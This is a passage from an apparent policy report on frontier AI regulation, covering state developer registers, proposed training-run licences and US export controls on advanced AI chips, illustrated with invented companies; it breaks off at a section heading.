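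The choice matters to a company of Larkfield's size. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If ten developers register and split the cost equally, Larkfield owes $1.04 million. If the shares follow revenue and the ten companies together earn $1 trillion, it owes about $8,300. Illinois uses the same undefined phrase and applies it to its agency's estimate of this year's costs plus any deficit from earlier years.

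### Who sees the information

New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The New York law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests but does not mention the registration statement. Journalists could therefore request Larkfield's list of investors, and the department would have to rely on the general exemptions in the state's records law to refuse. Officials may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies.

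In the EU, developers send their notifications through a secure platform, EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, but it must also protect trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues would keep their database "pragmatically confidential and secure". But their enforcement plan depends on customers being able to check whether a model is registered, so at least the names of registered models would have to be public.

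### Updates and missing filings

Owners and addresses seldom change, so New York's two-year renewal is reasonable for a register of companies. It would be far too slow for a register of training runs, because Larkfield could finish seven 100-day runs between renewals. None of them would count as a material change, since the law defines that term by reference to the information already on the form. DIGIT would learn about the new models through other duties, chiefly the public report due at each release and the quarterly summaries of internal risks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the current deadline for those summaries as 30 days after the end of each quarter.

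McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. To limit the work, a developer could group its models into families and keep full information only for the most capable ones.

The state penalties for not registering are small. Larkfield's chips cost $150,000 an hour at the rental price used earlier, so New York's fine of $1,000 a day equals the cost of 24 seconds of training. DIGIT must hold a hearing before imposing it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. The registration statement is arguably such a document. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

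The daily fine also has a drafting flaw. It applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but the New York law defines only a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer". Illinois copied the phrase. A court would probably work out what the legislators meant, but a company that has not filed could use the wording to contest the fine.

An EU fine could cost Larkfield more, since 3 per cent of its revenue is $24 million. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

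McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on what they call injunctive action, meaning court orders to do something or stop doing it, and less on fines. Under their plan, businesses that use a leading AI model would have to check that its developer had registered it, and could use only registered models. Presumably a court could then order a bank or a software company to stop using an unregistered model. A developer that ignored a fine would still lose its customers, and one missing entry could cost it far more than $1,000 a day.

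The plan works only once a model has customers. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research loses nothing by leaving it off the register. A scheme that relies on customers therefore needs a separate penalty for models used only inside the company. Internal use was among the state legislators' concerns, which is why they required summaries of its risks.

### Is a register worth having if it approves nothing?

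The case for a register rests on how little it burdens developers. Larkfield would be delayed only by the time it takes to fill in the form, whereas a licensing review could leave its chips idle. In return, officials learn whom the law covers and how many companies and models there are, which helps them plan staff and draft later rules. McKernon and colleagues compare a register with company registration, which requires a business to name an agent who can receive legal papers. Without a named agent, it is hard to begin a lawsuit. Registers also attract little political opposition. The Illinois bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

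Critics may object that this is paperwork that makes nobody safer, and they can point to weaknesses in existing laws. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and requires them only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. New York can penalise a company for breaking its own published safety plan, which gives the company a reason to promise little. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, theft of a model's parameters also counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. If thieves copied Larkfield's model and did nothing with it, Larkfield would ordinarily not have to report the theft.

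Much of this objection is right, but it concerns the safety plans and incident reports more than the register. A register should tell officials whom to question, and New York's does that fairly well. If something goes wrong with a model, DIGIT will have the names of three people to contact at the company. The register would be more useful if it also recorded training runs, and a developer could add planned compute and dates in an hour or two. A register cannot by itself ensure that its entries are true. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of developers' safety plans.

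Trade secrets are a more serious concern for a detailed register than for a short one. A rival or a foreign intelligence service would learn little from Larkfield's New York filing but much more from the registry proposal's entries on architecture, training data and security. A government database holding those entries for every leading developer would be an obvious target for hackers. To limit this risk, McKernon and colleagues would require only the information the register needs, with a high-level description of the architecture rather than the design itself. The state laws also let developers black out trade secrets in the documents they publish. A drafter can reduce the danger further by putting compute, dates and hardware on the central register and leaving descriptions of data and security at the company, where officials can inspect them on request.

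Some developers fear that a register is a first step to licensing, as Belfield imagined it might be. Hochul is already considering additions to the RAISE Act, including emergency mechanisms to shut down an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The comparisons McKernon and colleagues draw also weaken their assurance that a register can work without licensing. The US drug regulator's registers support a system of approval before sale, and the EU's chemicals register operates alongside a requirement for special authorisation of the most dangerous substances.

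Officials cannot turn a register into a licence by themselves. DIGIT can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, but the RAISE Act gives it no power to refuse a developer that files properly and pays, so New York would need a new statute to introduce permits. A register does make licensing easier to adopt, since the government would already know whom to license. It could also provide evidence that licensing is unnecessary, if the filings showed a handful of well-run companies with little to correct. So far, the only American attempt to register training runs, a federal reporting duty, has lapsed rather than grown into the licensing that developers fear.

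## Requiring permission before a large training run

Under a licensing law, a developer may not start a large training run until officials approve it, which New York's register does not require. A delay in reviewing the application can therefore hold up a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. No American law requires such permission to train a model. A few proposals would, but several others that journalists and critics have described as licensing would not.

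### From application to appeal

Suppose Larkfield needs a licence for its run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its application would contain the same technical information as a detailed register, plus an argument for allowing the run. Belfield bases this argument on the safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, which regulators require from anyone who builds or operates a nuclear power plant. Larkfield would forecast the new model's abilities from smaller models it has already trained, describe how it protects the parameters and list the tests it plans. Independent assessors could examine the application first, so the authority would not need to employ a specialist in every field.

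The legislature has to decide what this evidence must prove. An honest official could hardly ever approve a training run if the developer had to prove that the model will be safe. A standard of reasonable precautions would at least let officials compare Larkfield's security and testing with what other laboratories do. Senators negotiating a bill in September 2026 were considering a duty of this second kind, but Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

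A deadline for the decision does little unless the law also specifies what happens when officials miss it. An understaffed authority will let runs proceed unreviewed if silence counts as approval, and will block them for no reason if it counts as refusal. One compromise would give officials 30 days, plus a single 30-day extension if they give written reasons, and treat silence after that as approval. Larkfield could then apply two months before its chips became free, and waiting for the decision would not delay its run.

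Conditions let officials approve a run without trusting every forecast in the application. Officials might require Larkfield to keep the parameters on isolated machines, report any large overrun in compute, and pause for tests after every 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Larkfield would reach that amount about every 23 days, so it would stop four times. The chips would sit idle during each pause, but the company could resume from a saved copy.

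A licence for a single run ends with the run. If the authority licensed the company instead, Larkfield could train several models on one approval but would have to renew it every year or two, and the authority would consider its record each time. In either case officials need the power to withdraw the licence during training, because that is when they learn most about the model. A temporary halt is the better first step, since withdrawal may waste everything the developer has spent.

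A lawsuit can easily outlast a 100-day training run, so a scheme needs an internal appeal that takes days, with the option of going to court afterward. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the September draft would have let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Judges are usually more comfortable reviewing whether officials followed the procedure and explained their decision than whether a model is dangerous, which is a reason for the authority to put its decisions in writing.

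### Licences for runs and for data centres

The campaign group ControlAI sets out one of the fuller schemes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators, and its version for Britain gives the job to the AI Security Institute. Developers would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP and would have to submit a risk management plan that includes how they would shut the system down. Cloud companies and data centres with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a compute licence and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that add no significant capability.

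The threshold for the compute licence is low relative to the figure of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A data centre would need the licence if it had about 100 H100s, worth $3 million. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would take almost eight years to complete a run of that size, which 3,200 chips could finish in 90 days. A low threshold makes it harder to split a run among many small sites, but it would also require a university with a modest cluster to get a licence. The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 had a cluster threshold a thousand times higher.

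ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities at any level of compute, with penalties of licence loss, deletion of the system and criminal prosecution. One ban covers AI that improves other AI. Current frontier models already write internal code, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so a literal reading of the ban might put every leading laboratory in breach. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, and doubts that such a ban means anything without a clear definition.

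Belfield proposes moving from notification to compulsory risk assessments and then to required approval, eventually before release as well as before training. His scheme would keep companies that refuse oversight from getting large numbers of the newest chips, so the government would not have to find illegal runs and punish them afterwards.

The chip condition works best on companies that are still growing. A developer that already has 50,000 H100s could keep training on them for years, though it would fall behind rivals with newer hardware. The condition would also have to apply to cloud companies, so that Microsoft or CoreWeave asked for Larkfield's licence before renting it a cluster.

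The bill in Congress closest to a training licence is the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would then issue permits, decide what counts as advanced and update that definition as the technology changes. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Letting the department set the threshold avoids an outdated number in the statute, but it also lets one official decide which companies need permission.

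### The licence that Hawley and Blumenthal dropped

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, released an outline in 2023 that called for an independent body to license developers of "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023).

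Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's current bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would not require permission before training. Introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, it would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Nobody could release a covered system without meeting these duties, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. That is nearly half the daily revenue of Larkfield, which earned $800 million last year, but less than 1 per cent of the daily revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year.

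The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as prohibiting release until a model meets them. The department would test Larkfield's model and report the risks to the company, which could release the model the next day however bad the report was. The bill mentions licensing only in requiring the department to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements to Congress within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

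Even so, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into an active one, and noted that it provides no new money. The lack of money may matter more in practice, because a developer cannot complete its part in a programme that has no staff to test its model, and the bill leaves unclear whether the developer may release the model in the meantime.

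The Senate has not voted on the bill. Its sponsors pressed the leadership for a vote in September 2026 (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later Hawley was promoting a different bill, which would make companies liable for harm done by AI agents they designed recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). S. 2938 will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

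### Testing without a veto

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary testing. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

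An earlier draft allowed 90 days for that window, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The arrangement was voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that review windows and a class of trusted partners could become something regulators and customers expect of every developer. Larkfield could lawfully decline to take part, but a bank choosing between two models might prefer the one the NSA had seen.

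U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) in July 2026. The bill would require a developer to give the NSA a working copy of a frontier model, including its parameters, at least 21 days before release. The agency would respond with nonbinding guidance. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime, and notes that the bill does not provide for tests that take longer than 21 days or for disputes over results.

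Under the penalty clause, a developer that breaks the access rule would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model is on the market without the NSA's guidance. Suppose Larkfield hands over its model late and the NSA takes two months to write the guidance. On a literal reading, the fine could keep growing for those two months, although only the NSA can issue the guidance. Larkfield could avoid this by withdrawing the model and providing access within seven days of a formal notice.

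Other drafts would let the government stop a model but would not require developers to get its approval first. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its licences are for the independent organisations that assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft, under which only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, and only for an imminent threat that meets the casualty or damage thresholds in the state laws, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

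| Proposal | What the developer must do | Can the government say no? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Obtain a licence before training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Campaign proposal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Obtain a permit for advanced AI work | Yes | Introduced September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo audits, report incidents | Only by emergency order | Introduced mid-2026 |
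| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Join federal testing before release | No | No vote held |
| Warner bill | Give the NSA access 21 days before release | No | Introduced July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; access is voluntary | No | In force |

The regimes in the middle of the table differ from those at the top mainly in who bears the burden of proof. If the evidence about Larkfield's model is unclear, a licensing authority can refuse permission, and Larkfield must wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield could continue the run unless the secretary found an imminent catastrophe.

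None of these bills is close to becoming law. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats will control both houses from January, but in early December AP found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill. Trump has also suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

### Judging a model that does not exist yet

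The case for requiring permission in advance rests on harms that nobody could repair. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability insurance and compensation funds assume a company can pay for the damage afterwards, and that nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale AI companies themselves describe. It concludes that only licensing, testing before release and a power to halt the work would be enough. This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not establish that the start of training is the right time to require permission.

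Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. He takes this as a reason to act before the run, but it is also the main difficulty with requiring permission, because an official reading Larkfield's application has only the company's forecast. Engineers understand well the physics of the reactor designs that a nuclear regulator examines, but nobody can yet use a model's parameter count and a description of its training data to work out how skilled it will be at designing pathogens.

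An authority can, however, judge the developer's conduct in advance by checking whether Larkfield has protected its parameters against theft, limited what the model can reach during tests and named someone with the power to stop the run. It can assess what the model can do only later, at the pauses during training and in the tests before release. If the law divides the decision this way, officials give an opinion only when they have something to examine. The later stages still raise Lorica's question of who sets the criteria and who decides that a model is safe enough. Experts don't yet agree on the tests, so the law would have to let the criteria change and require the authority to publish them before applying them.

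Private auditors might make these judgements better than officials. In September 2026 the leading companies signed a voluntary commitment to employ external auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises it for letting developers choose auditors who need no government licence, which it argues avoids common failings of state licensing. However, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on the result, but Larkfield could still replace a strict auditor the following year unless the government assigned auditors.

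### Delay, incumbents and moving abroad

A 30-day wait would add almost a third to the cost of Larkfield's run if its chips stood idle. Belfield expects the burden to be small, because only five to ten companies can afford frontier runs, they make one or two a year, and they already assess the risks when planning them. But he was writing about runs of around 10²⁶ FLOP. A run at ControlAI's threshold costs about $21 million, and a company with 3,200 idle chips would lose roughly $7 million in 30 days, which is also about a third of the run's cost. Many more companies can afford runs of that size, and fewer of them employ regulatory lawyers.

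Delay also favours large companies over small ones. Google can use its chips to answer customers' questions while it waits, whereas a start-up that has rented a cluster for a single run may have no other use for it. Licensing protects incumbents further if they help write conditions based on their own practices. Hawley objects to giving AI companies any such role. His objection is reasonable even if the regulator wants competition, because most people who understand frontier training work for the companies it would license. A higher licensing threshold and a firm deadline for decisions would reduce the problem for newcomers.

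Developers might also train elsewhere. In the September post that Solender cites, Trump complained that Google wanted to build a huge plant in Finland because it found American permitting too difficult. If that is true, permits influence where companies build, but the example concerns permission for a building. Finland is also in the EU, whose AI Act applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained. An American law could likewise cover models trained abroad by making the licence a condition of sale in the United States. Larkfield would then still need the licence if it trained a model in Finland to sell at home. The condition would not cover a developer that kept its model for its own use abroad, or a foreign developer with no American customers.

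### Approving the wrong run, refusing the right one

Suppose officials approve Larkfield's run based on a forecast that the model will be no better at hacking than its predecessor. The forecast is wrong, and by day 70 the model can break into hospital networks. The licence requires tests only at the end of the run, and on day 80 thieves copy the model's parameters. Officials share the blame, and Larkfield's lawyers point out that the company met every condition. A mistaken approval can do more damage than having no scheme if the licence persuades the company and its customers to stop checking the model.

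In a wrongful refusal, officials doubt the same forecast and turn Larkfield down, though the model would have been harmless and useful. Larkfield loses its deposit on the chips and perhaps its investors. Nobody can prove the mistake, because the model is never built. Officials who face public anger over wrongful approvals but not over wrongful refusals will tend to refuse too often, so the law should require them to give reasons and let refused developers reapply with better evidence.

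Anthropic said that US export-control restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, The News International reports. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. This was a sudden stop rather than a refused licence, but it shows that a company can lose nearly three weeks of business before anyone settles whether the restrictions were a mistake.

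How cautious officials should be depends on the size of the harm they fear. On money alone, refusing a run makes sense when

probability of catastrophe × damage × chance that refusal prevents it > value of the run

Larkfield's run must be worth at least the $360 million the company is willing to spend on it. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the smallest that the state laws count, and refusing permission would certainly prevent it, refusal is justified only if officials think the catastrophe more than 36 per cent likely. If it would cost $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.36 per cent, or 0.72 per cent if there is an even chance that another developer would cause the same disaster anyway. Whether people find licensing obviously right or ruinous will therefore depend on whether they expect disasters on the larger scale. Officials cannot reliably measure the probability for a model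 that does not yet exist, so a power to pause and test during the run is easier to defend than a single decision at the start.

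## Licensing sales of advanced chips

The United States licenses some exports of the fastest AI chips but does not license training runs. BIS runs the export licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. ECRA does not cover domestic sales, so a cloud company in Texas can buy 50,000 chips and rent them to Larkfield without government approval. The Act also lets BIS issue rules without first publishing a proposal for comment, which BIS did twice for AI chips in 2026.

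Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's speed, the destination country, the buyer's ultimate parent company and the intended use. Suppose Senja, an invented data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur, orders 2,000 H100s from Dunmore, the invented chip seller, at $30,000 each, for a total of $60 million.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words, which comes to:

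TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions × bits per number

The TPP formula begins with a 2 because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (roughly 2 × 495 × 16). On 8-bit numbers the chip works twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP stays the same. The European Commission's count of training compute does not adjust for the length of the numbers.

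Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. Senja's order comes to 2,000 × 15,832, or about 31.7 million.

BIS's 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and had a fast interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that manufacturers could get round this by understating the interconnect speed or selling chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect condition and set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower one for small chips that are fast for their size. An H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold.

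CSIS also found that the drafters had underestimated how much a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. A per-chip threshold cannot stop developers from combining weaker chips, so BIS's later rules also use aggregate TPP.

### The destination, the owner and the use

The most important BIS country list for advanced chips is Country Group D:5, which contains about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS treats Macau the same way. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to countries in two other groups, which BIS maintains because of national-security and missile concerns. Shipments to Malaysia have also needed a licence since 19 November 2026, so Dunmore must now apply before shipping to Senja.

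The buyer's ownership can matter more than its address. If Senja's ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Shanghai, Dunmore would need a licence to ship to Senja anywhere in the world, including Germany. Otherwise a Chinese company could buy through a foreign subsidiary. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would count as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

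An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, such as weapons programmes or military intelligence, whatever its destination. The control applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and BIS counts awareness of a high probability of that use as knowledge. Dunmore therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions.

### Chips that never touch the United States

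TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, so controls on goods leaving American ports would not cover them. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. No leading chip factory operates without these, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced chip in the world.

US export law continues to apply to a chip after another company builds it into something else (The National Law Review, 2026). Under the "de minimis" principle, a foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts is normally exempt from that law. The November rule removes this exemption for anyone who knows the product will be used in a way the rule restricts. If a Taiwanese company builds H100s into servers and sells them to Senja from Taipei, it needs a licence from Washington, even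 though neither the company nor the servers have ever been in the United States.

The November rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have foreign factories make them. The manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip is controlled, and has fewer ways to show otherwise unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized". The rule has side effects in friendly countries such as Israel. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, and expects immediate disruption for any not already approved.

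Foreign companies comply mainly because they want to keep buying American technology. BIS can put an offender on its Entity List, which cuts it off from most US goods. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and new licence requirements. This pressure works only while foreign companies have no equally good supplier elsewhere.

### H200s for China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refused them unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

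To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a large model. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a per cent under the limit, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products already on sale. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, remains under the presumption of denial.

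The exporter must also certify several things about the sale:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for any of the exporter's advanced chips.
- The order will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips are not for military use, and no military user will get remote access to them.
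- An independent laboratory will test each shipment in the United States before it leaves.

BIS applies the volume cap to each product separately and measures it in aggregate TPP from the date the chip first reached American customers. If Dunmore has sold 30,000 of one model in the United States, it can send 15,000 to China, worth $450 million. A model designed only for China has no American sales, so its limit is zero. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* therefore predicts that Nvidia and AMD will gain and smaller manufacturers will lose, since those with few American customers can export very little.

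The cap is a weak limit on China's total computing power because it rises with American demand. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The cap better fits BIS's stated aim of keeping China's capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, where customers can also buy faster chips. But limiting what a Chinese laboratory could build with a given amount of compute depends on BIS refusing individual applications.

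The exporter's promise that sales to China won't take factory capacity from American customers is the hardest to verify. When TSMC's most advanced lines are full, almost any order from China takes a place that an American order might have filled. A strict official could refuse every application on that ground, while a lenient one could accept the exporter's word that nobody in the United States wanted the chips.

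The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. It checks that the chips are no faster than the application states, and it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The test does not cover who uses the chips afterwards. The exporter pays for the test, so the laboratory has the same reason to be lenient as a private auditor of AI developers. BIS has a stronger remedy against laboratories, because it can disqualify one at any time and for any reason. Exporters that used a disqualified laboratory lose case-by-case review until they find another.

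The rule relies on the buyer's know-your-customer checks to screen remote users of the chips. A Chinese cloud company must describe how it screens its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users based in, or owned from, China or seven other places. The buyer needs BIS's approval to share the parameters of models trained on the chips with users not named in the application. A cloud company gains and loses customers every week, so the list will soon be out of date. BIS expected the change to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is hardly enough time to compile such a list.

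The government also attached a 25 per cent charge to these sales, which can go ahead only if Beijing lets its companies buy the chips.

The new policy covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes denial. It is odd that the same company would have a better chance of approval for a data centre in China, since American officials might find the Malaysian one easier to inspect.

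### Renting what you cannot buy

For years, a Chinese company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received the results of calculations but no chip, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rented chips in these countries to Chinese customers, is now under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

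The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from 19 November 2026 to export advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

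At 15,832 each, 758 H100s are enough to cross the threshold of 12 million. With Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips are enough. At the 40 per cent utilisation used earlier, the 758 H100s do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about a fortieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ for training runs and a quarter of the EU's 10²⁵. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Renting them for 90 days would cost about $4.9 million at $3 per chip-hour.

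The threshold is therefore far too low to single out frontier training. Like the low threshold in ControlAI's compute licence, it makes splitting a training run harder but also covers many ordinary users, whose contracts BIS will have to review. It also restricts other important uses, such as experiments and running finished models.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold on its face ignores how long the chips are used. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend is above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years is below it. At the same utilisation, the second company could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than ten times the 90-day total for 758 chips. A threshold in chip-hours would fit the government's concern better, but a seller could not apply it before knowing how long each customer would stay.

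#### Linked data centres and middlemen

BIS adds up computing power across linked data centres, meaning sites connected by a physical or digital network so that they work as one. If Senja rents 300 H100s to Chinese companies at each of three linked sites, the count is 900 and it needs a licence. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, because BIS counts by data centre rather than by customer. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, but it could run ten smaller projects.

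The rule also covers rentals through intermediaries. If a start-up in Singapore rents Senja's chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, the chips count as serving the Beijing company.

Dunmore has to find all this out before it ships. BIS expects it to obtain Senja's customer checks, including whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer. Senja may regard information about its customers as a trade secret, but if it will not or cannot provide the checks, BIS presumes that Dunmore knows of a forbidden use unless Dunmore resolves the doubt first.

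#### Operators already serving Chinese customers

Suppose Senja has no Chinese customers when the chips arrive but signs a large Chinese customer a year later. BIS treats the change as a transfer within Malaysia, so Senja itself must apply for a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

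Operators that were already providing this much computing power before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, which may leave operators less than a month before the deadline.

BIS exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network, if the exporter files a report. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found a passage in the rule's introduction suggesting that recommender services also need a licence after 90 days, and advises companies to confirm the exemption before relying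 on it. Even if the exemption holds, it is hard to check that customers comply, because they can switch a chip from ranking videos to training a language model without moving it.

#### Five more countries

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass the chips on to others. The Commerce Department can add countries to this list. Holland & Knight reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities.

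A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence for the five countries, but the supplier must report these sales to BIS monthly, listing the product, its TPP, the quantity and the parties for each. Microsoft can therefore equip a Malaysian data centre with chips while Senja waits for a licensing decision. A customer in Kuala Lumpur who needs computing power this month will probably go to Microsoft.

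These rules treat a non-military Chinese company very differently depending on how it gets its computing power:

| How the company gets computing power | BIS policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buys H200s for use in China, shipped from the United States | Case-by-case review |
| Buys B200s for use in China | Presumption of denial |
| Buys H200s for its subsidiary in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
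| Rents 800 H100s in a large German data centre | Case-by-case review |
| Rents 700 H100s in the same data centre | No licence needed |
| Rents any number in a data centre in the United States | Not covered |

The National Law Review points out that the November rule does not apply to chips in an American data centre, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its Malaysian supplier could try a data centre in Virginia, where American officials would at least have jurisdiction over the operator.

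#### Can BIS regulate a rental?

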